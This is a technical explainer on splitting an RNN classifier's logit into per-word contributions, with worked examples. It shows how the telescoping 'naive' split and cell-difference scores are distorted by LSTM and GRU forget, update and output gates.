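# Splitting a recurrent network's prediction into per-word contributions, and why gates break the simplest split

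## How a recurrent network turns a sentence into a class score

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time, carrying a vector forward from each step to the next. When it classifies a sentence, it reads one word per step and computes its answer, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, from the vector it holds after the last word. Per-word attribution splits the score for that answer among the words, giving each a signed number for how much it raised or lowered the score. The simplest method credits each word with the change in the vector at its step. This method doesn't account for gates, which scale down the information from earlier words in the two best-known recurrent designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU).

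### From words to probabilities

To score the three-word review "fun but tedious", the network first looks up a word vector for each word, written x_1, x_2 and x_3. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from text, and words with similar uses tend to have similar entries. In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) used 300 numbers per word, starting from a ready-made collection called word2vec. The equations below follow their notation. A word's vector is the same whatever words surround it, so "tedious" enters the network in the same form whether or not "but" comes before it. Any influence of one word on another has to arise in the recurrent part.

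That part maintains the hidden state h_t, the vector the network holds after word t. It starts from zeros, h_0 = 0, and each step computes h_t from the old state h_{t−1} and the new word vector x_t. After the last word, word T, the classifier receives h_T and nothing else. An output layer multiplies h_T by a matrix W that has one row for each class:

```
z = W h_T        and so, for class c,        z_c = W_c h_T
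```

The number z_c is the logit of class c, its score before any conversion to a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion by comparing each logit with all the others:

```
y_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state has two dimensions and ends at h_3 = (−0.6, 0.5). With the rows W_pos = (2, 1) and W_neg = (−1, 1), the logits are z_pos = −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7 and z_neg = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The softmax then gives about 14% for positive and 86% for negative. These percentages depend only on the gap of 1.8 between the logits, so a word can raise the "negative" logit without making "negative" more probable if it raises the other logit by the same amount. With two classes, one can look at the difference between a word's two scores, as Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) did for the heat maps in *Beyond Word Importance*. Attribution still works on logits, because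 z_c is a weighted sum of the entries of h_T and a probability is not.

Many classifiers add a constant, or bias, to each logit, but the output layer of Du and colleagues has none. Since h_0 = 0 as well, a network that has processed no words gives every class a logit of exactly 0, and all of z_c can be divided among the words. A bias would add an amount that belongs to no word. Setting h_0 to zero is common. Murdoch and colleagues do it for the LSTM, and *GRU*, a documentation page for the software library PyTorch, lists zeros as the default.

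### The update equations

Recurrent designs differ in how they get from h_{t−1} to h_t. The plain RNN does it in one line:

```
h_t = tanh(W_hx x_t + W_hh h_{t−1} + b_h)
```

Training sets the matrices W_hx and W_hh and the bias b_h, which stay the same at every step. The tanh function squeezes each entry of the result to between −1 and 1. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point out that such a unit replaces its whole content at each step. Information about earlier words must therefore persist through repeated multiplication by W_hh and squeezing by tanh. This also makes the plain RNN hard to train on long sequences, because the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, usually shrink toward zero as they pass back through many steps.

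Gates ease both difficulties. A gate is a vector with entries between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. The network computes its gates afresh at each step from the current word and the old hidden state, using the logistic function σ to keep the entries in range. An LSTM has three of them, along with a separate memory vector, the cell state c_t, which also starts at zero:

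```
i_t = σ(W_ix x_t + W_ih h_{t−1} + b_i)         input gate
f_t = σ(W_fx x_t + W_fh h_{t−1} + b_f)         forget gate
o_t = σ(W_ox x_t + W_oh h_{t−1} + b_o)         output gate
g_t = tanh(W_gx x_t + W_gh h_{t−1} + b_g)      candidate
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t                cell state
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                          hidden state
```

The forget gate multiplies the old cell state. Despite its name, a value near 1 means that the memory stays. The input gate multiplies the candidate g_t, the new content that the step proposes, and the cell state adds the two products. The output gate multiplies the squeezed cell state and so sets how much of the memory shows in h_t; Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, describe this last operation as selective reading. In a single dimension, let the old cell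 value be 1.0, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the candidate −0.6. The new cell value is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An output gate of 0.5 turns it into a hidden value of 0.27, and an output gate of 0.9 into 0.48, with exactly the same memory underneath. (Some LSTMs, among them the one Chung and colleagues tested, also feed the cell state into the gates. The equations above leave that out.)

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the GRU as a simpler relative of the LSTM. They report that a tanh unit without gates gave them no meaningful result in early trials. The GRU has two gates and no separate cell state:

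```
r_t = σ(W_rx x_t + W_rh h_{t−1} + b_r)                  reset gate
u_t = σ(W_ux x_t + W_uh h_{t−1} + b_u)                  update gate
g_t = tanh(W_gx x_t + r_t ⊙ (W_gh h_{t−1}) + b_g)       candidate
h_t = u_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − u_t) ⊙ g_t                   hidden state
```

A GRU multiplies the old hidden state by the update gate and the candidate by one minus that gate, so the more it keeps of the old state, the less it adds of the candidate. An LSTM can keep its whole memory and still add new content at full strength. Each entry of a GRU's state is a weighted average of its old value and the candidate, so it stays between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's cell state can grow beyond that range. Earlier in the step, the reset gate r_t controls how much the old state contributes to the candidate. When r_t is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current word, as if the sentence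 began there, but the old state can still pass into h_t through the update gate.

Papers differ on whether an update gate value of 1 keeps the old state or replaces it. Cho and colleagues multiply the old state by the gate, so 1 means keep. PyTorch and Du and colleagues use the same convention, as does u_t in the equations above. Chung and colleagues multiply the old state by one minus the gate, so 1 means replace, and *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) does the same. The difference is easy to overlook, but it can change even the sign of the result. With an old value of 0.8, a candidate of −0.5 and a gate of 0.9, the new value is 0.67 under the "keep" convention and −0.37 under the "replace" convention.

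Sources also differ, in a smaller way, on when to apply the reset gate. The equations above apply it after the matrix W_gh has mixed the entries of the old state, and PyTorch does the same for efficiency. Chung and colleagues apply it before the matrix, but found in preliminary experiments that the two forms performed equally well. According to Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for software written in Rust, the "after" form comes from the first version of the paper by Cho and colleagues, and the "before" form comes from its latest revision.

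A bidirectional GRU consists of two independent GRUs, one processing the sentence from first word to last and the other from last to first. The output layer receives their concatenated final states.

### Dividing a score among the words

Post-hoc attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to one of a trained network's predictions, without altering the network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of numbers (a_1, …, a_n), where a_i is the contribution of input feature i to the prediction relative to a baseline input. The definition includes a baseline because blaming a cause involves comparing its presence with its absence. For a sentence classifier, the features are words, and a word's contribution is its signed share of a logit.

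Most such methods aim for completeness, the property that the contributions sum exactly to the quantity they are meant to explain. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) distinguishes methods that use a reference input, whose contributions should sum to the difference between two outputs, from methods that use none, whose contributions should sum to the output itself. The second form is natural for a network with h_0 = 0 and no output bias, where the contributions of all T words must add up to z_c. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. For example, if the "positive" logit of "fun but tedious" is −0.7 and the words contribute 0.9, −0.2 and −1.4, then "tedious" lowered the logit by 1.4, twice the size of the final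 score. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a sanity check, most useful when the score itself matters and not just the winning label, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

This check is weak, though, because shares of 100.9, −0.2 and −101.4 also sum to −0.7. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes the general objection that completeness constrains only the signed sum, so a method can inflate one contribution and cancel it with another. Even reasonable methods can satisfy completeness and disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x_1 · x_2, with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from the baseline to the input, gives each input ½ when the baseline is (0, 0). When the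 baseline is (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both results are complete and neither contains an error, because they measure the change from different baselines.

Faithfulness is the harder requirement. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because every explanation simplifies and will have some counterexample.

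An explanation of how a network classified a sentence can differ greatly from a sensible reading of that sentence. Du and colleagues found that one of their LSTMs mistakenly gave a 99.97% negative prediction for a sentence that calls an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". Their attribution method assigned the largest share of that prediction to "terribly". This is an absurd way to read the sentence, but it is a plausible account of what the network did, because the word vectors were fixed and the training set contained few uses of "terribly" to mean "extremely".

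A word's effect can also be measured without looking inside the network. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased a word, ran the model again and recorded the change. The deletion effect of a word or phrase is this change measured on the logit, z_c for the full sentence minus z_c for the sentence without it. It is negative when the deletion raises the logit. Li and colleagues found that a bidirectional LSTM did better on the unfavorable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" when "revelatory" was erased. They also found that gated networks were more sensitive than a plain RNN to the loss of most sentiment words. Erasing "greatest" scored 5.6 for an LSTM and 0.7 for the plain RNN, although "hated" scored lower for the LSTM, at 3.5 against 4.3. Part of the gap may come from their formula, which divides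 the change in log-likelihood by the original log-likelihood. When a network is confident and right, that divisor is close to zero, so even a small change can produce a large score.

Deletion effects need not sum to the logit. In the model that multiplies two inputs, setting either one to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1 and the effects sum to twice the score. The effect also depends on how the word is deleted. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, list two variants, leaving the word out and replacing its vector with zeros. These differ in a recurrent network because a zero vector still takes up a step, during which the gates rescale the old state. Bastings and Filippova also warn that a shortened sentence may be unlike anything in the training data, so that the score drops because the input is odd and not because an important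 word is missing. Du and colleagues found that deleting irrelevant words sometimes caused large drops by breaking the grammar, so they tested faithfulness only by deleting whole sentences. The deletion effect is the most direct evidence of what a network does without a word, but it is a noisy measure of a single word's importance.

### Why attention weights and gate values fall short

Recurrent classifiers with attention already produce a number for each word. Their output layer uses a weighted average of all the hidden states instead of only the last one, and the weights are positive and sum to one. Researchers disagree about whether these weights explain the prediction. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) called attention one of the most studied mechanisms in language processing and the most controversial in the debate on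 explanation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights are often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights can yield equivalent predictions. Other researchers replied that such findings do not make attention useless as an explanation, and Bastings and Filippova grant that it may serve other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster.

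Using attention weights to identify which words moved a class score raises more basic objections. An attention weight has no sign and isn't specific to a class, so a high weight on "tedious" doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the score for "positive". The weight also applies to a hidden state, and the state at "tedious" already contains information from "fun" and "but". Finally, a network that classifies from h_T alone has no attention weights.

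Every LSTM and GRU has gate values, but they too lack a sign and a class. There are also many of them: the LSTM of Du and colleagues has 150 dimensions, and so 450 gate values per word. Murdoch and colleagues discuss earlier work that followed these internal values along a text and found a few memory dimensions with a clear meaning, such as one that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks. Most dimensions had no identifiable meaning, and it remained unclear how they combined into a prediction. A forget gate of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of some quantity at that step. Whether this raised or lowered the class score depends on the sign of the quantity, what later gates did to it, and the weight that W_c gives to that dimension.

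A word's share of the logit already takes the output weights into account. Murdoch and colleagues note that this share can be read like a coefficient in logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, because a positive value raises the class's score and a negative one lowers it. Since z_c depends on the sentence only through h_T, we can find these shares by working out how much of h_T comes from each word.

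## Splitting the final state into one change per word

The simplest way to divide h_T is to compare the hidden state before and after each word. The change at word t, h_t − h_{t−1}, is that word's increment. The increments add up to the final state, and multiplying each by W_c gives that word's share of the logit of class c.

### The telescoping sum

For a three-word review, the derivation starts from h_3, then subtracts and adds back each earlier state:

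```
h_3 = h_3 − h_0                                     because h_0 = 0
    = (h_3 − h_2) + (h_2 − h_1) + (h_1 − h_0)       h_2 and h_1 cancel
```

The same step works for any number of words, and multiplication by W_c distributes over the sum:

```
h_T = Σ_{t=1..T} (h_t − h_{t−1})
z_c = W_c h_T = Σ_{t=1..T} W_c (h_t − h_{t−1})
```

Sums of this kind are called telescoping because the intermediate terms cancel. The naive split gives word t the share W_c(h_t − h_{t−1}). For example, the states for "fun but tedious" might be (0.3, 0.3), (0.1, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.5). The last is the final state from the earlier example, and the rows are again W_pos = (2, 1) and W_neg = (−1, 1).

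| Word | State after the word | Increment | Share of "positive" | Share of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| but | (0.1, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| tedious | (−0.6, 0.5) | (−0.7, 0.0) | −1.4 | 0.7 |
| Sum | | (−0.6, 0.5) | −0.7 | 1.1 |

The derivation uses only the network's starting state, so the identity holds for any sequence of vectors that starts at zero and ends at h_T. For example, it holds when the first two states are (50.3, 0.3) and (50.1, 0.5), which no tanh network could produce. These states give the absurd "positive" shares of 100.9, −0.2 and −101.4 mentioned earlier. Completeness follows from arithmetic alone, so it is not evidence that the word at a step produced that step's increment.

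### Two published forms

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, applied the idea to the LSTM's memory. The final hidden state is o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T), and they split the squeezed cell state while holding the last output gate fixed:

```
z_c = Σ_{j=1..T} W_c ( o_T ⊙ (tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_{j−1})) )
```

Here j counts the words, and the sum telescopes because c_0 = 0. Each term is a cell-difference score. Murdoch and Szlam write the result as a product, by taking the exponential of each term:

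```
β_{c,j} = exp( W_c ( o_T ⊙ (tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_{j−1})) ) )
exp(z_c) = β_{c,1} · β_{c,2} · … · β_{c,T}
```

Since exp(z_c) is the numerator of the softmax, each word multiplies the class's unnormalized score by the word's factor β. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged. When Murdoch and Szlam searched for phrases that a network relied on, their candidate phrases were runs of words with factors above 1.1, equivalent to additive shares above about 0.095.

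Any additive split can be converted in the same way. The "positive" shares in the table become factors of 2.46, 0.82 and 0.25, whose product is 0.50, or exp(−0.7). With two classes, dividing a word's factor for one class by its factor for the other gives its effect on the odds. The odds of "positive" against "negative" start at 1. "Fun" multiplies them by 2.46, "but" by 0.55 and "tedious" by 0.12, which leaves 0.17, the same 14% to 86% as before. Murdoch and Szlam make a similar comparison for phrases, dividing a phrase's average factor for one class by its average factor for the other.

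In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) wrote the product with hidden states instead of cell states and credited the method to Murdoch and Szlam. They used it for RNNVis, a visual tool for inspecting recurrent networks. In 2019, Du and colleagues presented the additive hidden-state form as a "naive attribution approach" and used it as the starting point for their own method.

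For an LSTM, the two forms have the same total but can divide it differently. The hidden-state increment contains two different output gates:

```
h_t − h_{t−1} = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) − o_{t−1} ⊙ tanh(c_{t−1})
```

In the earlier one-dimensional example, a higher output gate raised the hidden value from 0.27 to 0.48 with the memory unchanged. If the last word has only this effect and the class weight is 1, the naive split assigns it 0.21, while the cell-difference score assigns it 0 and assigns all 0.48 to the earlier words. The scores differ because the naive split uses hidden-state increments, which track changes in what the output layer would receive, while cell differences track only changes in the memory. A GRU has no separate memory, so only the hidden-state form applies to it directly.

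### What a word's score measures

In a network that processes a sentence from left to right, h_t depends only on the first t words. W_c h_t is therefore the logit that the classifier would give if the text ended there, and a word's share is the difference between two such logits:

```
W_c (h_t − h_{t−1}) = z_c(x_1 … x_t) − z_c(x_1 … x_{t−1})
```

In the example, the "positive" logit starts at 0, rises to 0.9 after "fun", falls to 0.7 after "but" and ends at −0.7. An output bias would cancel in the differences between successive logits. Cell-difference scores don't measure these changes, because a text that ended at word t would use the output gate o_t, not o_T.

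The score of a phrase from word q to word r is the sum of its words' shares, which telescopes to W_c(h_r − h_{q−1}). If the phrase ends the sentence, this score is the full sentence's logit minus the logit without the phrase, which is the deletion effect. In the example, "but tedious" scores −1.6, and deleting it raises the logit from −0.7 to 0.9, the logit of "fun" alone. If the phrase opens the sentence, h_{q−1} is zero, so the phrase's score is the logit it would get as a complete text.

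The match with the deletion effect holds only if deleting words means leaving them out, not replacing them with zero vectors. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) computes an omission score for each word by measuring how the unnormalized class score changes when a window of N words is left out, averaged over all windows that contain the word. With N = 1, this score is the deletion effect of a single word. An earlier omission score, in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016), measured how far the vector for the whole sentence moved when a word was left out, so it was not specific to any class.

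For a phrase in the middle of a sentence, the naive score compares the text through the phrase with the text before it, and both leave out the later words. The score may differ from both the effect of deleting the phrase and the logit for the phrase alone. In a bidirectional network, even the last word's score does not exactly match its deletion effect, because it adds the forward half's deletion effect to the backward half's score for that word alone.

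The naive split thus measures the first word without any context and the last word with all of it. This matters most when words repeat each other's information. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid favoring any position by adding the features in every possible order and averaging the gain from each. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user weight some orders more than others. If all the weight goes to the reading order, and absent words are simply left out, the result is exactly the naive split. (Frye and colleagues instead average over plausible values of the absent features.)

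They tested a time-ordered version on a recurrent network that detected epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Averaged over the data, the time-ordered values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. A seizure usually lasts far longer than a second, so the later steps mostly repeated information already in the early steps, though they were no less informative on their own. Likewise, in a review that calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", the naive split can give most of the credit to whichever word comes first.

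Differences between successive predictions have a clearer meaning when the network has learned to predict the outcome at every step. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) use these differences in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them. They train an LSTM to predict an episode's total reward at every step, and assign each step the change in that prediction. With ideal predictions, this is the change in the expected outcome given everything observed so far. They prefer this approach to methods such as Integrated Gradients, which also use information from later in the sequence, but recommend other methods if the network can't predict the outcome at every step.

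Sentence classifiers often fail this condition, because training usually evaluates only the answer after the last word. A network rarely trained to classify a review from the opening "the" alone may produce a large, meaningless logit at that point, and the next word is then credited with the opposite change. The classifier does output a logit of 0.9 after "fun", but this may be a poor forecast of how the review will end.

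Because the network reads words in order, a word's naive score is also fixed before the next word arrives. This is a problem for words that mainly change the effect of later words. In "I do not dislike cabin cruisers", an example from Du and colleagues, "not" may barely change the logit on its own but reverse the effect of "dislike", and the naive split then assigns the reversal to "dislike". *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) addresses the same problem in other kinds of sequences. Its method, WinIT, sums an observation's importance over a window of steps, since the observation can affect predictions at all later steps.

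### The full-transfer assumption

The prediction depends on the final state h_T, but the naive split measures each word's effect when it enters. A word's increment equals its contribution to h_T only if the increment reaches the final step unchanged. Du and colleagues point out that the method therefore assumes all the evidence gathered by step t−1 is transferred to step t. They note that the LSTM, the GRU and the bidirectional GRU violate this assumption because their gates pass on only part of the old state.

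The assumption holds exactly in a pure accumulator:

```
h_t = h_{t−1} + g(x_t)
```

The function g can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it depends only on the current word. The increment h_t − h_{t−1} is then g(x_t), and no later step alters it. Suppose g produces the three increments in the table above. Without "fun", the final state would be (−0.9, 0.2) and the "positive" logit would be −1.6, so the deletion effect of "fun" is −0.7 + 1.6 = 0.9. Without "but", the logit would be −0.5, so its deletion effect is −0.2. Without "tedious", the logit would be 0.7, so its deletion effect is −1.4. Each word's deletion effect equals both its naive share and the logit it would get alone.

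An accumulator achieves this by ignoring word order. "Tedious but fun" would get the same logit of −0.7, although a reader would probably take it as the more positive review. "Not" could never reverse "dislike", because each word adds the same amount wherever it appears.

Some LSTMs come close to an accumulator. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial, the memory cell originally carried its old value forward with a fixed weight of 1. The forget gate later replaced this weight so that the network could reset its memory, which might otherwise keep growing on continuous input. Full transfer therefore held for the original cell state, but what each step added could still depend on earlier words through the input gate and the candidate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a version built for attribution that removes this dependence by setting all the gates to 1 and computing the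 new content from the current input alone. Its cell state is a pure accumulator, but it still passes through a tanh before the output.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, also use additive updates. Each component adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) splits the final vector into these outputs and projects each on the output weights, much as the naive split does with increments. The projections summed to within 0.0001 of the actual logits. However, each term belongs to a component rather than a word, and what a component adds depends on what earlier components have added. The terms are therefore not independent, even though the stream carries each output forward in full.

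A plain RNN lacks both properties of the accumulator, even though it has no gates. Take one dimension, no bias and a class weight of 1, and set the weight on the old state to 1, as in an accumulator:

```
h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} + input_t)
```

Let "fun" supply an input of 1.0, "but" 0 and "tedious" −1.5.

| Word | Input | State after the word | Naive share | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
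| but | 0 | 0.64 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| tedious | −1.5 | −0.70 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

The naive shares sum to the logit of −0.70, but only the last word's share equals its deletion effect. "But" supplies no input, yet its share is −0.12, because the tanh shrinks the old value of 0.76 to 0.64. With a weight of 0.5 on the old state, the share would be −0.40. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, warn of a related problem in medical time series, where predictions can shift over time for reasons other than the newest observation. They argue that a measure of importance has to control for such shifts, but the naive split has no term for them.

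The share of "fun", 0.76, is more than three times its deletion effect. Without "fun", the final state would be −0.91, close to the lower limit of tanh, and adding the word at the start raises it only to −0.70. The share correctly measures how much "fun" changed the state at the first step, but most of that effect is gone by the last step.

The increment of "tedious" also depends on what came before. It is −1.34 after "fun but" and would be −0.91 at the start of a review. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (2016) points out that in recurrent networks in general, what a sequence of characters contributes depends on the hidden state at its start. Ming and colleagues averaged out this variation by taking the mean of a word's increments over all its occurrences in a text collection, using cell states for LSTMs. In an LSTM with 600 memory dimensions per layer, the responses to "he" and "she" were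 similar, and the response to "for" was very different. Such averages describe a word's typical effect on the memory, but a single prediction depends on the increments in one sentence.

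## What forget, update and output gates do to the changes

In LSTMs and GRUs, early evidence also fades because gates scale down old content. We can use the gate values at each step to calculate how much of an increment is new content and how much is the loss of old content.

### The update gate

Subtracting h_{t−1} from both sides of the GRU's state equation gives the increment:

```
h_t           = u_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − u_t) ⊙ g_t
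h_t − h_{t−1} = (1 − u_t) ⊙ g_t − (1 − u_t) ⊙ h_{t−1}
              = (1 − u_t) ⊙ (g_t − h_{t−1})
```

Step t adds the new content (1 − u_t) ⊙ g_t to the state, and the update gate removes the old content (1 − u_t) ⊙ h_{t−1}. The naive split assigns both terms to word t, although the removed content came from earlier words.

For example, in a one-dimensional GRU with a class weight of 1, the word "great" could raise the state from 0 to 0.8. Two neutral tokens follow, such as punctuation marks. Each has an update gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0, so it halves the state and adds nothing.

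| Token | Write | State after the token | Naive share | Part of the write left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.2 |
| neutral | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| neutral | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The final logit of 0.2 comes entirely from what remains of "great". The naive split gives "great" 0.8 and the neutral tokens a total of −0.6, as if they were evidence against the class. Both columns sum to the logit, so a completeness check can't distinguish between them.

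The same thing happens to any word's evidence in a longer text. If word s writes w_s, the gates reduce it step by step:

```
added at step s:           w_s
removed at step t > s:     (1 − u_t) ⊙ u_{t−1} ⊙ … ⊙ u_{s+1} ⊙ w_s
left after step T:         u_T ⊙ … ⊙ u_{s+1} ⊙ w_s
```

The word "great" adds 0.8, and later steps remove 0.4 and 0.2, which leaves 0.2. The naive split credits each word with everything it adds and subtracts each later removal from the credit of the word read at that step. The total is still correct because the removals equal the difference between what a word added and what remains.

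Under the naive split, a word's share can even have the wrong sign. A positive word gets a negative share if it is less positive than the text before it. In one dimension with a positive class weight, the share has the sign of g_t − h_{t−1}, not of g_t. Suppose that "good" follows "great", with a previous state of 0.8, a candidate of 0.6 and an update gate of 0.5. The candidate adds 0.3, but the gate removes 0.4 of the earlier evidence, so the state falls to 0.7 and "good" gets a share of −0.1. With a candidate of 0.8, its share would be 0.

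Two different words can also get the same share. After "great", a neutral token with a gate of 0.5 lowers the state from 0.8 to 0.4. "Tedious", with a gate of 0.75 and a candidate of −0.8, would also lower it from 0.8 to 0.4. Both words get a share of −0.4, but the neutral token's share comes entirely from shrinking the earlier state, while half of the share for "tedious" comes from its own negative content.

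This mixing is hard to avoid in a GRU, whose single update gate sets both the write and the loss. (The candidate also draws on the old state, through the reset gate, so a write isn't purely the current word's content.)

### The forget gate

For the LSTM's cell state, the same subtraction gives:

```
c_t − c_{t−1} = i_t ⊙ g_t − (1 − f_t) ⊙ c_{t−1}
```

An LSTM writes i_t ⊙ g_t to the cell, and the forget gate alone determines how much of the old cell state is lost. With a forget gate of 1, the increment equals the write, whatever its size. With a forget gate below 1 and an input gate of 0, the step only removes content. If "great" writes 0.8 to an empty cell and two neutral tokens each have a forget gate of 0.5 and write nothing, the cell state goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, as the GRU's state does.

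The classifier receives this memory only after it passes through the tanh and the output gate. If the final output gate is close to 1, Murdoch and Szlam's cell-difference scores are the changes in tanh(c_t), which are 0.66 for "great" and then −0.28 and −0.18 for the neutral tokens, for a sum of 0.20. The tanh shrinks larger values a little more, but the score for "great" is still over three times what remains of its contribution at the end, and the neutral tokens still get negative scores.

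Murdoch and Szlam themselves found that their cell-difference scores produced many false positives because the scores don't account for what the forget gates do between a word and the end of the text. In one example, an LSTM had to find who starred in the film *West Is West* from a text that described the film as a sequel and ended by naming its star, Aqib Khan. The cell-difference scores varied widely from word to word and were hard to interpret. When Murdoch and Szlam took the later forget gates into account, most words scored as irrelevant, and "it stars" and the actor's name stood out. Both sets of scores describe the same network and text, so the extra variation came from the scoring method. This is only one example, though, and scores that are easier to interpret don't necessarily describe the network more accurately.

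### The output gate

An LSTM's hidden state can also change when its memory doesn't, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. The increment separates into a change in memory and a change in the output gate:

```
h_t − h_{t−1} = o_t ⊙ (tanh(c_t) − tanh(c_{t−1}))     change in memory
              + (o_t − o_{t−1}) ⊙ tanh(c_{t−1})       change in output gate
```

Suppose the cell state stays at 1, so its tanh is 0.76. If the output gate moves from 0.9 to 0.1, the hidden value falls from 0.69 to 0.08. The naive split gives the current word a share of −0.61, although the evidence in the cell state has not changed. If the gate returns to 0.9 at the next word, that word gets +0.61.

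| Token | Cell state | Output gate | Hidden state | Naive share | Cell-difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1 | 0.9 | 0.69 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| neutral | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.61 | 0 |
| neutral | 1 | 0.9 | 0.69 | +0.61 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In this example, the naive share of "great" is correct, and only the neutral tokens have misleading scores. Closing the output gate hides the memory without erasing it, so the evidence is available again when the gate reopens. A forget gate of 0.1 would have permanently removed nine tenths of it.

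The cell-difference form avoids this distortion because it multiplies every change in memory by o_T, the only output gate the network applies to the final memory when it computes the logit. Earlier output gates can still affect the memory indirectly, because step t computes its gates and candidate from h_{t−1}. Any such effect appears in later cell differences.

In the hidden-state form, the output gate can also assign a loss to the wrong word. Suppose the first neutral token halves the memory, from 1 to 0.5, while its output gate falls to 0.1. Its naive share is −0.64, close to the −0.61 it got without forgetting. When the gate reopens at the second token, that token gets +0.37 instead of +0.61, so nearly all of the loss appears in the share of a word that removed nothing. The cell-difference form correctly assigns the loss to the first token's step, although the erased content belonged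 to "great".

GRUs don't have this problem. Chung and colleagues note that a GRU exposes its whole state at every step, so changes in its hidden state are always changes in its memory.

### Overrated early words and spurious later scores

Forgetting causes two kinds of error. Early words get shares that are too large, because the naive split counts evidence that later gates remove. Later neutral words get spurious scores with the opposite sign to the fading evidence. If "dull" writes −0.8 instead of "great" writing 0.8, the same two neutral tokens get +0.4 and +0.2, and a heat map would show them as praise. The first word of a text can have only the first kind of error, the last word can have only the second, and the words between them can have both.

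Du and colleagues describe both errors. They tested the naive split on reviews that join two sentences with "but", and report that it may give the first sentence a false positive score. This happens because the sum telescopes, so the first sentence always gets the logit it would have as a complete text. If the update gates fell to 0 at "but", nothing from the first sentence would reach the final state, yet its score would stay the same. The word "but" would get a score that cancels the first sentence's score, plus the contribution of what "but" itself writes to the state.

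In another of their examples, a GRU classified a sentence beginning "enormously likely, partly because it is aware" as positive with 99.2% confidence. The naive split gave negative scores to "partly", "it" and the comma. Fading positive evidence would produce this pattern, but it isn't the only possible cause. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered inputs and doesn't use increments, also gave irrelevant words negative scores in this sentence.

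Scoring whole phrases removes part of the error. "Great" and the two neutral tokens after it have a combined naive score of 0.2, which is correct because the initial gain and the later losses fall within the same phrase. Errors remain only where a phrase's evidence fades after the phrase ends, or where evidence from earlier words fades during the phrase.

The overrating of early words grows with the length of the text. *Slower is Better* (2021) shows that an LSTM's cell state decays exponentially when the forget gate is constant and the network adds nothing new. A gate value of f leaves a fraction fⁿ of a word's write after n further words:

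| Gate value at every step | Left after 10 words | Left after 50 words | Left after 159 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 85% |

The last column corresponds to the first word of a 160-word text, about the average length of the Yelp reviews that Murdoch and Szlam used. Even with gates of 0.99, a fifth of that word's increment remains at the end of the text.

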